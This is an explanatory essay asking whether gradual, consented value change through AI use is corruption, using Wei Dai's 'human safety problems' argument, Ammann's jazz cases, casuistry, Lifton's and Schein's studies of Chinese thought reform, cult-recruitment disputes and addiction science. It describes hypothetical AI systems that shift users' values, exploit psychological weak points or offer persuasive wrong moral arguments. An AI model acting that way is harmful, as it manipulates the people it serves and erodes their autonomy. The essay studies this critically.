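# Does gradual, consented value change from AI use count as corruption of values?

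## The question and the method of judging by agreed cases

In writing on AI safety, the corruption of human values means a change in what people care about that counts as damage to them rather than growth. Familiar examples are brainwashing and deliberately engineered addiction, which people with very different ethical views condemn. Chatbots and other AI systems now advise people, keep them company and argue with them about politics and morals, usually at the user's request. Someone who talks to such a system every day may come to care about different things. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a slow, willing change can ever be corruption, and about how to tell.

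Ruth, an invented but ordinary user, is a bookkeeper who starts using an AI assistant in January to draft letters to clients. By spring she is asking it whether to accept a promotion, how to answer her sister, and whether she owes her father the Sundays she has always given him. The assistant is patient, asks sensible questions, and often brings up her right to look after herself. A year later, she puts her own peace of mind above family duty, which used to decide most things for her, and she has let her seat on the parish council lapse. She accepted the terms of service and could have stopped using the app at any time. She is glad of the change and thinks she sees her life more clearly, but her sister thinks something has improperly influenced her. The question is whether anything went wrong.

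A value is a lasting standard for judging what matters, unlike a factual belief (the promotion pays more) or a passing preference (for a free evening tonight). *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates four layers of preference: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, are the most abstract and persistent layer, and they guide choices in many areas of life. Ruth's wish for a quiet Sunday is a short-term want, while the demotion of family duty is a change in values.

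Value drift is a change in a person's values that builds up over many small steps, with no single moment of decision. Consent is agreement given before or during an interaction, while endorsement is approval of one's changed values afterward. Coercion means getting someone to comply by force, threat or confinement. Ruth's values drifted, she consented to the conversations, she endorses the outcome and nobody coerced her.

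The change in Ruth's values does not by itself show that the assistant did anything wrong. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that values differ between generations depending on how secure people were when young, that older adults come to care more about close relationships, and that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their first preference was weak. Societies also shape values on purpose. Schools try to instil fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. If all influence on values counted as corruption, these cases would count too, so any fault in Ruth's year must lie in something more specific.

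### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, argued in 2018 that even "aligned" AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its users want, could corrupt their values by helping them. He started from two known faults of machine-learning systems. One is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs, often slightly altered ordinary pictures, that lead a system to a confident wrong answer. The other is poor performance under distributional shift, when conditions stop resembling the system's training data. People also formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and Wei Dai saw no reason to expect those values to be free of the same faults. He used the term "human safety problems" for the ways human judgment or values can fail under new or heavily optimized influence.

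A well-meaning AI could trigger such failures in several ways. It could give people new powers, or put them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than they could mature morally, so that their value judgments became essentially random. It could offer options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, similar to video games and social media but more compelling. By trying to find out what a person likes most, it would in effect search for inputs that make that person's values misfire. It could also give someone who sincerely asked for help a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Wei Dai granted that new addictions would arrive without AI, but he expected AI to speed up the invention of such things more than the understanding of how to handle them.

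He also worried about AI that tries to change people's values for someone else's benefit. He thought such manipulation was easier than defending against it, because a manipulator can measure success simply by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act on them. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also stunt the moral development that the defence was meant to protect.

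Other researchers accepted the basic claim more readily than the analogy. One replied that people ought to be able to notice mistaken quick value judgments through explicit reasoning, which has worked well in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and deliberation check each other, but he doubted that the check would hold under pressure. Both can err in the same direction, as they do in motivated reasoning, and one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where people have already defeated this safeguard in others. Another researcher agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values, but thought that the remedies would have little in common with those for software. The researchers were arguing from an analogy, without measurements, and Wei Dai himself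 later asked for research that would show how large the problem is.

### Can a value system be misaligned with itself?

A reader of the 2018 argument asked what it could mean for human values to have adversarial examples. When an image classifier labels a school bus an ostrich, people can check the label against the bus. The reader argued that a person's values can't be checked this way because they are themselves the standard, unless one believes in objective morality, in which case engineers should presumably align AI with that rather than with anyone's personal values. Values may be inconsistent or always changing, but the reader saw those as different problems. The reader also questioned the idea that people would answer randomly, arguing that a person faced with two completely alien situations would more likely be indifferent between them. Anyone who argued the person out of that indifference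 would probably have changed a belief about the facts rather than the person's values.

The objection matters a lot for Ruth. If her present values are the only standard that applies to her, then her approval of them settles the question, and her sister is only saying that she liked the old Ruth better.

Wei Dai conceded that he had no formal account, but answered that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. In his view, a value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, has a better claim to be a person's own than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A value formed by applying old standards to a wholly new situation seems closer to the cosmic-ray case. He also suggested that people apply their values to mental models of the world, never to the world directly, so an error in the model can distort the judgment.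 Ineffective charities, he thought, may succeed because they appeal to whatever part of the mind estimates how much good a gift does. He suggested that philosophical reasoning might distinguish sound extensions of a person's values from bad ones by finding a right way to extrapolate from the less arbitrary values.

Some philosophers hold that a person's values can be defective even if the person holds them sincerely. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that discredits them. That would give Wei Dai the outside standard he needs, but it helps him less than it first appears, because if the values people start with are defective, moving away from them could be an improvement, and Ruth's assistant might have helped her.

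Another reader argued that if nobody can ever recognise the situations in which human values misfire, the problem is insoluble, and that if people can recognise them, as they do with social media addiction, their complete values never misfired. The second conclusion is hasty, because people can take years to recognise such a situation, and friends and onlookers can see it while the person affected doesn't. Still, Wei Dai's replies depend on philosophical work that nobody has finished, and Ruth's sister needs an answer before then.

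### Judging by likeness

She may not have to. Suppose that captors starve, isolate and threaten a prisoner until he sincerely adopts a new creed. Almost everyone would agree that the creed is still open to criticism, and they wouldn't need a theory of value to say so. Yet if a value system could be judged only by its own standards, nothing would be wrong with the prisoner's new values once they had replaced his old ones. The objection therefore proves too much, because it would clear the captors as well as the assistant.

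An agreed case is one that people with different moral theories all judge to be corruption of values. Candidates include thought reform in prison camps and addiction that a company designs into a product. We can then judge a disputed case by how far it resembles the agreed cases and where it differs.

Philosophers call this way of reasoning casuistry. According to the encyclopedia entry *Casuistry*, the word began in the seventeenth century as an insult aimed at theologians who studied "cases of conscience". The entry defines casuistry today as resolving moral perplexity by interpreting general rules in light of particular circumstances. The practice flourished in the sixteenth century, when Europeans faced a series of questions that their inherited rules did not cover.

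The modern revival of casuistry came out of committee work. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, served together from 1975 to 1978 on the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, and the article *Bioethics* traces their interest in casuistry to those years. The commission's members came from different professions and moral traditions. Jonsen and Toulmin recalled in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the commissioners still agreed on most of their practical recommendations, but that "the one thing they could not agree on was why they agreed about it". They disagreed when the discussion turned to principles.

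Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, broke the procedure into steps. The casuist begins with the morphology of a case, meaning its circumstances and the maxims people invoke about it ("family comes first", "you cannot pour from an empty cup"). In the next step, taxonomy, the casuist compares the new case with similar ones, starting from a paradigm case with a clear verdict, and judges it by the likenesses and differences. Jonsen's last term, kinetics, refers to how one judgment shifts others. Unprecedented circumstances can turn a marginal case into a paradigm, so an episode involving AI that looks borderline today might one day be the example people argue from.

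It is unclear how far the commissioners did without theory. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) argues that the reasoning of ethics commissions differs only superficially from that of moral philosophy, properly understood. But a method can use some theory without requiring a final one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* reports that most philosophically minded writers in bioethics avoid applying grand theories directly to practical problems, and work somewhere between pure casuistry and moderately general rules.

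A related debate in the philosophy of language bears more directly on the claim that values cannot go wrong. From the 1940s, Norman Malcolm and later Antony Flew used the paradigm-case argument against sceptics who denied that everyday things such as space, time or free will exist. A paradigm case is a model example, the kind about which people say, "If this isn't one, nothing is." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* compares it to the lump of platinum in Paris that once defined the kilogram. On this comparison, denying that a paradigm case of a thing is a case of it is like denying that the lump weighs a kilogram. The first premise of Flew's mature argument is the plain fact that some men marry the women they love without threats or pressure. The second is that such marriages are paradigm cases of acting freely. Flew concluded that free actions exist.

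The same form of argument applies to the corruption of values. Captors have starved, isolated and threatened prisoners until the prisoners adopted new creeds. These are paradigm cases of corrupting someone's values. Therefore corruption of values exists, and a theory that makes it impossible must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

Critics of the original argument showed that it depends heavily on its factual premise. Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, attacked Flew's hope of settling old philosophical problems by appeal to the ordinary use of words. He observed that people learn what "miracle" means from stories, and that their understanding of the word doesn't show that miracles happen. An agreed case of corruption must therefore have actually occurred, which rules out a film about hypnotised assassins, however strongly audiences agree that it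 shows corruption.

### Where the method is weak

Calling something brainwashing already condemns it, so "Brainwashing corrupts people's values" is close to true by definition. Two people can both accept that sentence and still disagree completely about whether a strict boarding school brainwashes its pupils. The remedy is to describe each agreed case in terms that a defender of the practice could accept, recording who did what to whom, for how long, and what happened afterwards, and only then to ask whether it corrupted anyone's values. Flew's insistence on plain matters of fact serves the same purpose.

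Disagreement about the outcome is harder to remove. One commentator on Wei Dai's argument remarked that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. When a young man leaves a closed religious community, his parents may think he has been corrupted, while his new friends congratulate him on getting free. The same commentator pointed out that the natural baseline is disappearing. Judging whether AI corrupted people's values seems to require knowing what they would have valued without it, which becomes harder to work out the longer people and AI systems live together. Even before AI, the baseline included values shaped by powerful people and institutions. Rulers have stirred up jingoism for their own ends, and employers have some part in how highly people value professional success. Common sense about which changes are acceptable has also changed a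 great deal over the centuries, so agreement among people living today is fallible evidence.

Another difficulty is deciding what makes two cases alike. Arras, in *Getting Down to Cases*, found problems with the casuists' account of which cases are morally significant, and with their handling of indeterminacy and consensus. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, complains that most people who reason from cases are not very explicit about how they resolve inconsistencies between their judgments or draw principles from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concedes that nobody can identify, just by looking at a paradigm case, the features that make it one. The prisoner with the new creed was hungry, frightened, cut off from his friends and at the mercy of people who wanted something from him. Ruth shares at most one of these conditions with him, and the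 dispute is about whether that one matters.

Defenders of casuistry reply that the method is more reliable when a new case is compared with two or more paradigms. A feature found in every agreed case of corruption, however much the cases differ, is more likely to explain the verdict than one found only in prisons. Innocent cases help just as much, because a feature that captors share with good teachers and good friends cannot be what makes the captors guilty.

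### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Nora Ammann, who works on questions between philosophy and AI safety, argues in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes occur. In a longer version of the argument, she makes a comparison of this kind between two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. He struggles at first but ends up loving the music. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses coercive persuasion, psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make every member feel the same.

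Because Daniel and Elsa arrive at the same value, the value itself cannot explain the difference between their cases. Ammann concludes that legitimacy is procedural, meaning that it depends on how the change came about. This avoids the puzzle about standards, since nobody has to decide whether loving jazz is good, or whether the old self or the new one should judge that.

She proposes self-determination as the criterion, which depends partly on how far the person directs the process. Daniel acted on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of a good that he could not yet fully appreciate. Self-determination also depends on how far the person can correct the change by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then wore away her capacity to stop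 or change course.

Ammann's remaining example is closer to Ruth's case. Finley had no particular view of jazz until a recommendation system began showing videos about its joys. Within a few weeks Finley was obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts. Finley didn't start with an inkling of jazz's value, the company's economic incentives shaped what the system offered, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nothing comparable to Elsa's treatment happened to Finley. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Ruth did more than Finley to start her own conversations, but she wanted help with letters, not a new view of her family.

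Readers found cases that strain the criterion. One noted that a drug given to someone without their consent looks like an illegitimate source of new values, yet few people object to antidepressants, which can also change what a person cares about. Voluntariness seems to explain the difference, but a patient could take a drug willingly and suffer a terrible effect that nobody foresaw. The same reader then described a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes the person who takes it one per cent more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the person more willing to take the next, so they could voluntarily end up with values they would have found horrifying at the start. Because the person consents to every pill, requiring self-determination at each step does not obviously rule out this kind of value drift.

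A different reader argued from the other side that a good change might have to be impossible to interrupt, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let each person back out. She thought that giving up the standard risked much worse. She offers self-determination as a starting point and has said that it needs testing against parenting and education, where adults shape children's values long before the children can direct the process.

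The contrast between Elsa and Daniel in the jazz pair shows that something in the process matters, but not which thing, because Elsa's cult coerces its members, drugs them and exploits their psychological weak points all at once. To find out, we have to consider each part of the process separately and ask the same questions about every case.

### Eight questions for every case

1. Was there coercion? Force, threats and confinement are the most conspicuous features of the prisoner's case, and for many people they may account for the whole verdict. If they do, Ruth's assistant is in the clear at once.

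2. Did anyone conceal anything? A person may agree to an interaction without knowing who is behind it, what it is for or what it tends to do to people. Consent then covers less than it appears to.

3. Did the influence bypass the person's reasons? A drug changes what someone wants without offering any consideration that the person could weigh. An argument offers one. Wei Dai's wrong but irresistible argument falls awkwardly between the two, since it addresses a person's reasoning and defeats it.

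4. Did the influencer gain? Teachers draw salaries and friends enjoy company, so some gain is compatible with innocence. The question is whether the influencer profited from the change itself, as a recommendation company may from Finley's new obsession.

5. Did the influence shut out other views? This covers physical isolation and also the milder case in which one voice gradually crowds out the rest. Ruth still has a sister who disagrees with her, though she may consult her less.

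6. Could the person still step back or leave? Ammann's requirement of course-correction belongs here. An unlocked door is weak evidence by itself, because the change may have removed the wish to use it.

7. Would the earlier self have objected? Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers decisions such as whether to adopt a child, which may alter the values of the person who makes them. He argues that the chooser should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. The Ruth of last January would then be one member of the group, whose objection counts for something without settling the matter.

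8. Did the change harm the person by the person's own standards? An observer who disapproves of the new values will be tempted to count them as the harm, and this question rules that out. The safest evidence comes from standards that the person held before the change and still holds after it. If Ruth cared about her health, her savings and her friendship with her sister last January, and cares about them now, then a loss in any of them is a loss that both Ruths would recognise.

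## Thought reform and religious recruitment

The prisoner who adopts his captors' creed has real counterparts. After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communist Party tried to change the whole population's outlook through a programme it called thought reform. Party workers ran it in villages, offices and universities, and in prisons, where the government held several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and professionals. The American journalist Edward Hunter translated a colloquial Chinese name for the process as "brainwashing", and people soon took the word to mean an irresistible method of mind control.

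Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, spent seventeen months in Hong Kong studying thought reform, starting in January 1954. He interviewed 25 Westerners, many of them only days out of prison, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland. He usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner and saw many of them again three or four years later. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he reports that all 25 Westerners went through the same general sequence of pressures but reacted very differently.

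### Inside the prison

One of them was a French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent. He had practised in China for twenty years when five men with revolvers arrested him in a Shanghai street. They put him in a bare cell, eight feet by twelve, with eight Chinese prisoners who could earn merit towards their own release by reforming him. The cellmates sat him in the middle and took turns shouting that he was a spy, which they called a "struggle". A judge then questioned him for ten hours and insisted that the government never arrested an innocent man. When Vincent kept denying any crime, the judge had his hands cuffed behind his back and his ankles chained. He had to eat from a bowl like a dog, and he needed his cellmates to open his trousers so he could urinate.

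They did not let him sleep for eight days and nights. He invented an American spy ring, but the judge rejected the story when the details didn't hold together. He then recited every conversation he could remember from his twenty years in China. By the end he was agreeing to any number the judge suggested for how many pieces of intelligence he had passed on.

Lifton divides the process into twelve steps, and Vincent had now been through most of the early ones. His captors attacked his identity by telling him that he was not really a doctor, and kept accusing him until he felt guilty without knowing of what. They made him betray himself by denouncing friends and colleagues. At the breaking point he feared annihilation and hoped for a quick death.

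After about two months, Vincent had to start describing his past from "the people's standpoint". Telling an American correspondent that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery now counted as giving military intelligence, and telling another acquaintance the price of shoes counted as giving economic intelligence. The conversations had taken place, and he only had to accept a new description of them.

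Then the treatment suddenly improved. The guards took off the chains, the judge spoke kindly, and Vincent could sleep for eight hours a night. In Lifton's account, this leniency gives a desperate prisoner a way out and makes him a grateful partner in his own reform. The leniency was also conditional: three times Vincent objected that he had not done something, and the guards put the chains back on for two or three days.

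Vincent spent much of the rest of his three and a half years in prison in group study, for ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, and each of the others gave an opinion and criticised everyone else's. The group treated silence as resistance, so he learned to offer "wrong thoughts" for his cellmates to correct. At first he only said what they wanted to hear, but over weeks and months he began to believe it.

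The reformers also used ideals that the prisoners already held. An instructor asked a missionary priest whether he believed that people should serve others. The priest said yes. The instructor then asked who had made the priest's bed and swept his floor at the mission, and the priest had to admit that a servant had. Lifton calls this step "logical dishonouring" and considers it the most dangerous part of thought reform, because the guilt it draws on is genuine. This step also complicates the third of the eight questions, about influence that bypasses a person's reasons. Chains and sleeplessness bypassed the prisoners' reasons, but the instructor made a fair point about the servant that a friend might also have made.

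In the last steps before release, the prisoner came to feel in harmony with the people around him, made a final confession and was "reborn". He could be a priest or a doctor again, provided he sympathized with Chinese Communism. Lifton counts the confusion after release, when the prisoner belonged fully to neither world, as the twelfth step.

Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, preferred the term "coercive persuasion". *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) divides the process into three stages called unfreezing, changing and refreezing. Unfreezing weakens whatever keeps a person's attitudes stable. Schein's *Brainwashing* describes how hunger, cold and lack of sleep weakened the prisoner physically, while the authorities stopped his letters and made almost every decision for him. In the crowded cells, even sleeping prisoners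 had to turn over together on a signal.

Changing began when the prisoner saw that his cellmates sincerely believed in reform. He came to identify with one or more of them, understood why they thought him guilty, and began to judge his own past by their standards. Refreezing is the stage in which the new attitudes settle. Schein thought that how long they lasted depended on whether they fitted the person's other values and whether people at home supported them.

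Schein thought the group cell was crucial to the process. Whatever defence a prisoner tried, at least one cellmate was likely to see through it, and another might be similar enough to him to serve as a model. Schein also cited Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure to support his view that a unanimous group is almost impossible to resist.

### How many people changed, and for how long

The method produced very few lasting converts considering the effort involved. Lifton classed 15 of the 25 Westerners he studied as "obviously confused" when they were released, and divided the rest into apparent converts and apparent resisters. Three or four years later he could find only one true convert among the 25, and had heard of one or possibly two more among the scores of other released prisoners he knew about. Most of his subjects were by then more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

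The convert was a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon. He defied his captors courageously at first, but three and a half years after his release he was still praising their methods, and he told Lifton that he supported Charles de Gaulle's return to power in France if Moscow did. But he put his church first and said he would never have signed the Communists a "blank check". Jane Darrow, a Canadian teacher imprisoned for more than four years, defended her captors just as warmly when she got home, but gradually gave up that position.

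Schein's figures support this. He estimated that perhaps no more than fifty Westerners went through the full process, and he called successful conversion rare. Conversion required an already susceptible prisoner and a prison that ran its group cells skilfully. Most successes came from one prison in Peking. Some of the Americans who came out sounding like Communists later wondered how they could have believed what they had said, while others wavered between the two sides. A few remained convinced of their guilt and were grateful to the Chinese for reforming them.

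These numbers matter because a case can serve as an agreed example of corrupted values only if it actually happened. Simon's case did, as did the few others like it, but the captors far more often produced false confessions, obedience and confusion. The record does not match the familiar picture of prisons turning captives into believers. People can rightly condemn what the captors did without supposing that it permanently changed the prisoners' values.

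Lifton's subjects who rejected the creed still feared being under anyone's total control, but they also consistently told him that they had become stronger and more sensitive to other people's feelings. He thought this came from having survived the worst and kept some self-respect. So a person can be glad of a change that came from an ordeal nobody should have to undergo.

Simon himself saw how much the judgment depends on one's opinion of the Communists' views. He told Lifton, "If you say they are false, then it is all brainwashing stuff." Someone who thought the views were true would say that the captors had helped. Most people would reject that defence, because chaining a man and keeping him awake for eight days is wrong even if he learns something true. But the defence is harder to answer when there is no physical coercion.

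### What the prison case leaves unsettled

During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried a milder version of thought reform on several thousand United Nations prisoners of war, and the outcome gives some idea of what force could do by itself. According to Schein, more than 40 per cent of the prisoners died in the first six months of captivity. The camp authorities removed the officers, recruited informers, gave compulsory daily lectures, and delivered only letters that contained bad news or nothing of interest. Schein found virtually no ideological conversion, although many prisoners cooperated in some way. Estimates of how many did so range from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on what counts as collaboration.

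Hunger and fear were therefore not enough. Schein considered it essential to place each man in a small cell with committed believers, which the camps didn't do. The lectures were also crude, and one speaker told his American audience that very few of them owned cars. But the camps differed from the Peking prison in several ways at once, and nobody designed the comparison as an experiment, so it cannot show that a group of believers would have succeeded without the chains.

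Many of Lifton's Chinese subjects had attended "revolutionary universities", where courses usually lasted about six months. Some students came because an official had strongly suggested it, while others applied voluntarily, hoping to find a place in the new society. The students were not prisoners, but anyone who wanted a career had good reason to conform. Lifton concluded that it was extremely difficult to say where exhortation ended and coercion began. All fifteen of his Chinese subjects had left the country, so they provide little evidence of how often the courses succeeded.

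A better indication came in 1957, when the government briefly invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign. Intellectuals who had been through years of thought reform attacked the party bitterly. News of unrest in Hungary and Poland had reached them, and Lifton took the outburst as evidence that thought reform depended on closed communication. When the party struck back, the critics recanted almost at once, and Lifton suspected some of them felt real guilt as well as fear.

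Released Westerners also tended to lose their new convictions once they could hear other views. Isolation therefore seems to have sustained the beliefs, though this doesn't show that it created them. Like Elsa's jazz cult, the prison combined force with isolation, confession and control of information, so condemning it doesn't show which of these made it wrong. Religious groups that recruit people without locking them up provide a comparison with almost no force.

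### From prisons to new religions

Lifton made this comparison possible near the end of his book, where he proposed eight criteria for judging how closely any environment resembles thought reform. He called the first and most basic "milieu control", meaning control over what people hear, read and say, and eventually over what they allow themselves to think. The second, "mystical manipulation", means staging feelings and events so that they appear spontaneous and seem to serve a higher purpose. Under the third, the "demand for purity", members divide the world into absolute good and absolute evil.

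*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* lists five more criteria. A group that meets them makes its members confess constantly (the cult of confession) and puts its doctrine beyond question (the "sacred science"). It gives members stock phrases that cut thinking short (loading the language) and expects them to trust the doctrine over their own experience (doctrine over person). It also claims the right to decide whose lives count (the dispensing of existence). Such a group may use force, but it can meet all eight criteria without imprisoning anyone.

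In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents in the United States and Europe saw these patterns in the new religions their adult children were joining. Some hired "deprogrammers", who tried to talk members out of their beliefs and sometimes abducted them first. In *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*, Hassan says Lifton's book was instrumental in his deprogramming from the Unification Church in 1976. In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that cult leaders were studying the same chapter, apparently to show that their groups were different. He was willing to call a group a cult if it combined a charismatic leader, patterns similar to thought reform, and exploitation of its members.

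The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954, was the best-known target. Its recruiters invited young people to a weekend of lectures and friendly company, and those interested could go on to longer workshops. Many who joined gave up jobs or studies and moved into the church's centres. Such a sudden change looked like brainwashing to their families.

The British sociologist Eileen Barker spent several years testing that explanation and published the results in 1984 as *The Making of a Moonie*. She attended workshops, stayed in the church's centres and interviewed members at length. She also gave members a detailed questionnaire and compared their answers with those of people from similar backgrounds who had not joined. She collected further accounts from former members and parents. Unlike critics who relied on converts' stories, she had information on people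 who had come to the workshops, so she could see how many of them the church failed to recruit.

Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended workshops in the London area in 1979. Around 90 per cent did not join. Most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than one in twenty of the original guests were still full members by then. She also found little sign that the people who joined were unusually weak or suggestible. She concluded that brainwashing could not explain who joined, since almost everyone exposed to the workshops had been able to refuse.

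This is strong evidence that the recruiters had no irresistible technique. It is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong with the recruiting, because the prisons also made few lasting converts. Lifton found one true convert among 25 prisoners (4 per cent), and nobody takes that figure as a defence of the captors. The two groups are hardly comparable, since only the workshop guests had chosen to come. But a low success rate doesn't by itself show that a method of influence is acceptable.

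The two cases differ sharply on the sixth question, whether the person could still step back or leave. A member who left the religious movement might lose friends, a home and a sense of purpose, and might fear for their soul, but guards did not bring them back. Most of Barker's joiners did leave, which Dr. Vincent could not have done at any stage.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Margaret Singer, an American clinical psychologist, became the most prominent defender of the idea that such groups practised thought reform. She had worked with Schein on tests of prisoners returning from Korea, and later interviewed many former cult members. In the 1980s, she and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argued that newer groups had improved on the Chinese methods. They argued that a group could attack a person's sense of self more effectively than a jailer could, and without physical confinement, by offering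 affection and then making it conditional. Members might be free to leave in principle but unable to imagine doing so.

Critics, including the psychologist Dick Anthony and many sociologists of religion, replied that Singer was using research on captives to explain what free people did. Lifton and Schein had found few converts even in prison, so the critics doubted that a weekend retreat could work better. They also objected to her evidence, because former members whom deprogrammers had persuaded to leave often said they had been brainwashed, while people who had left on their own seldom did. And they worried about religious freedom, since parents and courts could use the theory to override an adult's unpopular beliefs.

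In 1983, the American Psychological Association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, chaired by Singer. The task force submitted its report in 1986, but the following May the responsible board declined to accept it, saying that it lacked the scientific rigour and even-handedness needed for the association's approval. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Critics treated the decision as a rejection of the theory, while Singer's supporters cited the second statement to argue that the board had rejected only the report and left the question open. Her supporters are right about the wording, but the board's failure to find enough evidence does little to support the theory. Singer and Ofshe later sued the association and several of their critics, and the courts dismissed the claims.

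A court had considered the idea earlier, in a case that did involve captivity. A revolutionary group kidnapped the newspaper heiress Patty Hearst in 1974, and she later took part in one of its bank robberies. Lifton testified about coercive persuasion at her 1976 trial, but the jury convicted her. The verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought her values were her own, because they were deciding whether she was legally responsible for the robbery. People can believe that captors changed someone's mind and still hold that person responsible.

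Courts found recruitment without captivity harder to judge. In 1988, the Supreme Court of California ruled that David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former members of the Unification Church, could sue for fraud. They said that recruiters had hidden the church's identity from them, and the court reasoned that they might have agreed to take part without knowing what they were agreeing to. But it rejected a claim of false imprisonment based on warnings that Leal's family would be damned if she left. The association had joined a brief against Singer's theory in this case, then withdrawn. Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman*, a federal judge in California refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify that a religious group's thought reform explained a defendant's crimes. He found that scientists did not sufficiently accept the theory as applied to groups that used no physical force. Lawyers have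 also used the older doctrine of undue influence in disputes over religious gifts.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki offered a more careful version of Singer's position in the 1990s. He argued that critics who counted how many guests refused to join were testing the wrong claim. In his view, brainwashing explains why some committed members find it hard to leave, because a group can gradually make leaving more distressing. This fits some groups better than Singer's version does, and the low joining rate Barker found does not refute it. The high rate of leaving counts against it as a general account of the Unification Church, though it might still be true of the minority who stayed.

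Management And Accounting Web summarises an interview in which Schein drew a close parallel between brainwashing and learning in business organisations. If he was right, some of the same psychology is at work in an ordinary company, so finding it in a church is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A critic of the church has to point to something that a decent employer would not do.

Deceptive recruitment and separating recruits from their families come closest to passing that test. Molko and Leal's complaint about deception makes sense even to someone who thinks brainwashing is a myth, because people who don't know who is inviting them can't properly decide whether to go. Separation deprives recruits of the people most likely to notice a change and argue with it. Many people condemn both practices, though the case against separation is less clear, since monks, soldiers and students also leave home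 and some people have good reason to leave their families. But they disagree about whether a convert who knew what the group was, kept in touch with home and could walk out has suffered any corruption of values. Religious recruitment is therefore a disputed case, and only the prison can serve as an agreed one.

In prison thought reform, captors coerced prisoners, isolated them from other views, gave them no way out and gained politically from the process. The prisoners objected from the start, and they recognised the harm it did by standards they had held all along. The captors used arguments that engaged the prisoners' reasoning as well as pressure that bypassed it. The Unification Church normally recruited without force and left converts a way out, but it gained members and labour from conversions, and some of its recruiters concealed who they were and drew converts away from their families.

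## Addiction engineered by product design

The captors in China used force on their prisoners from the day of arrest, so the prison case cannot show whether corrupting someone's values requires force. Addictive products are a better test because their makers don't force anyone to use them. A smoker buys the first packet willingly and may smoke for months before finding it hard to stop, and no single cigarette causes the addiction. People with very different moral views still condemn a company that deliberately designs a product to addict people gradually, even though its users consented at first.

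### How wanting separates from liking

For much of the twentieth century, researchers explained addiction by saying that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) points out that this doesn't explain why people get addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also doesn't explain why people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

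Robinson and Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed another explanation in 1993. It grew out of experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Most scientists then believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in key reward areas still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths, although they never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, the pull towards a reward, and that liking, the pleasure of having it, depends on something else.

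Their incentive-sensitization theory combines this with two findings about drugs. Repeated, spaced-out doses make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as the sight of a lighter. This change can last for years after the last dose. Since only wanting depends on this system, wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. The wanting comes in bursts, often when the person comes across a reminder of the drug, and stress makes it stronger.

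Studies of people support the distinction between wanting and liking. One followed drinkers for ten years and found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. They said both were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

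Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction and later extended it to gambling. Reminders of gambling set off unusually strong activity in the same brain circuits in compulsive gamblers. The most striking evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease, who are less prone to addiction than others when unmedicated. Some Parkinson's medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients on them may develop strong new urges, including to gamble, shop or binge on food.

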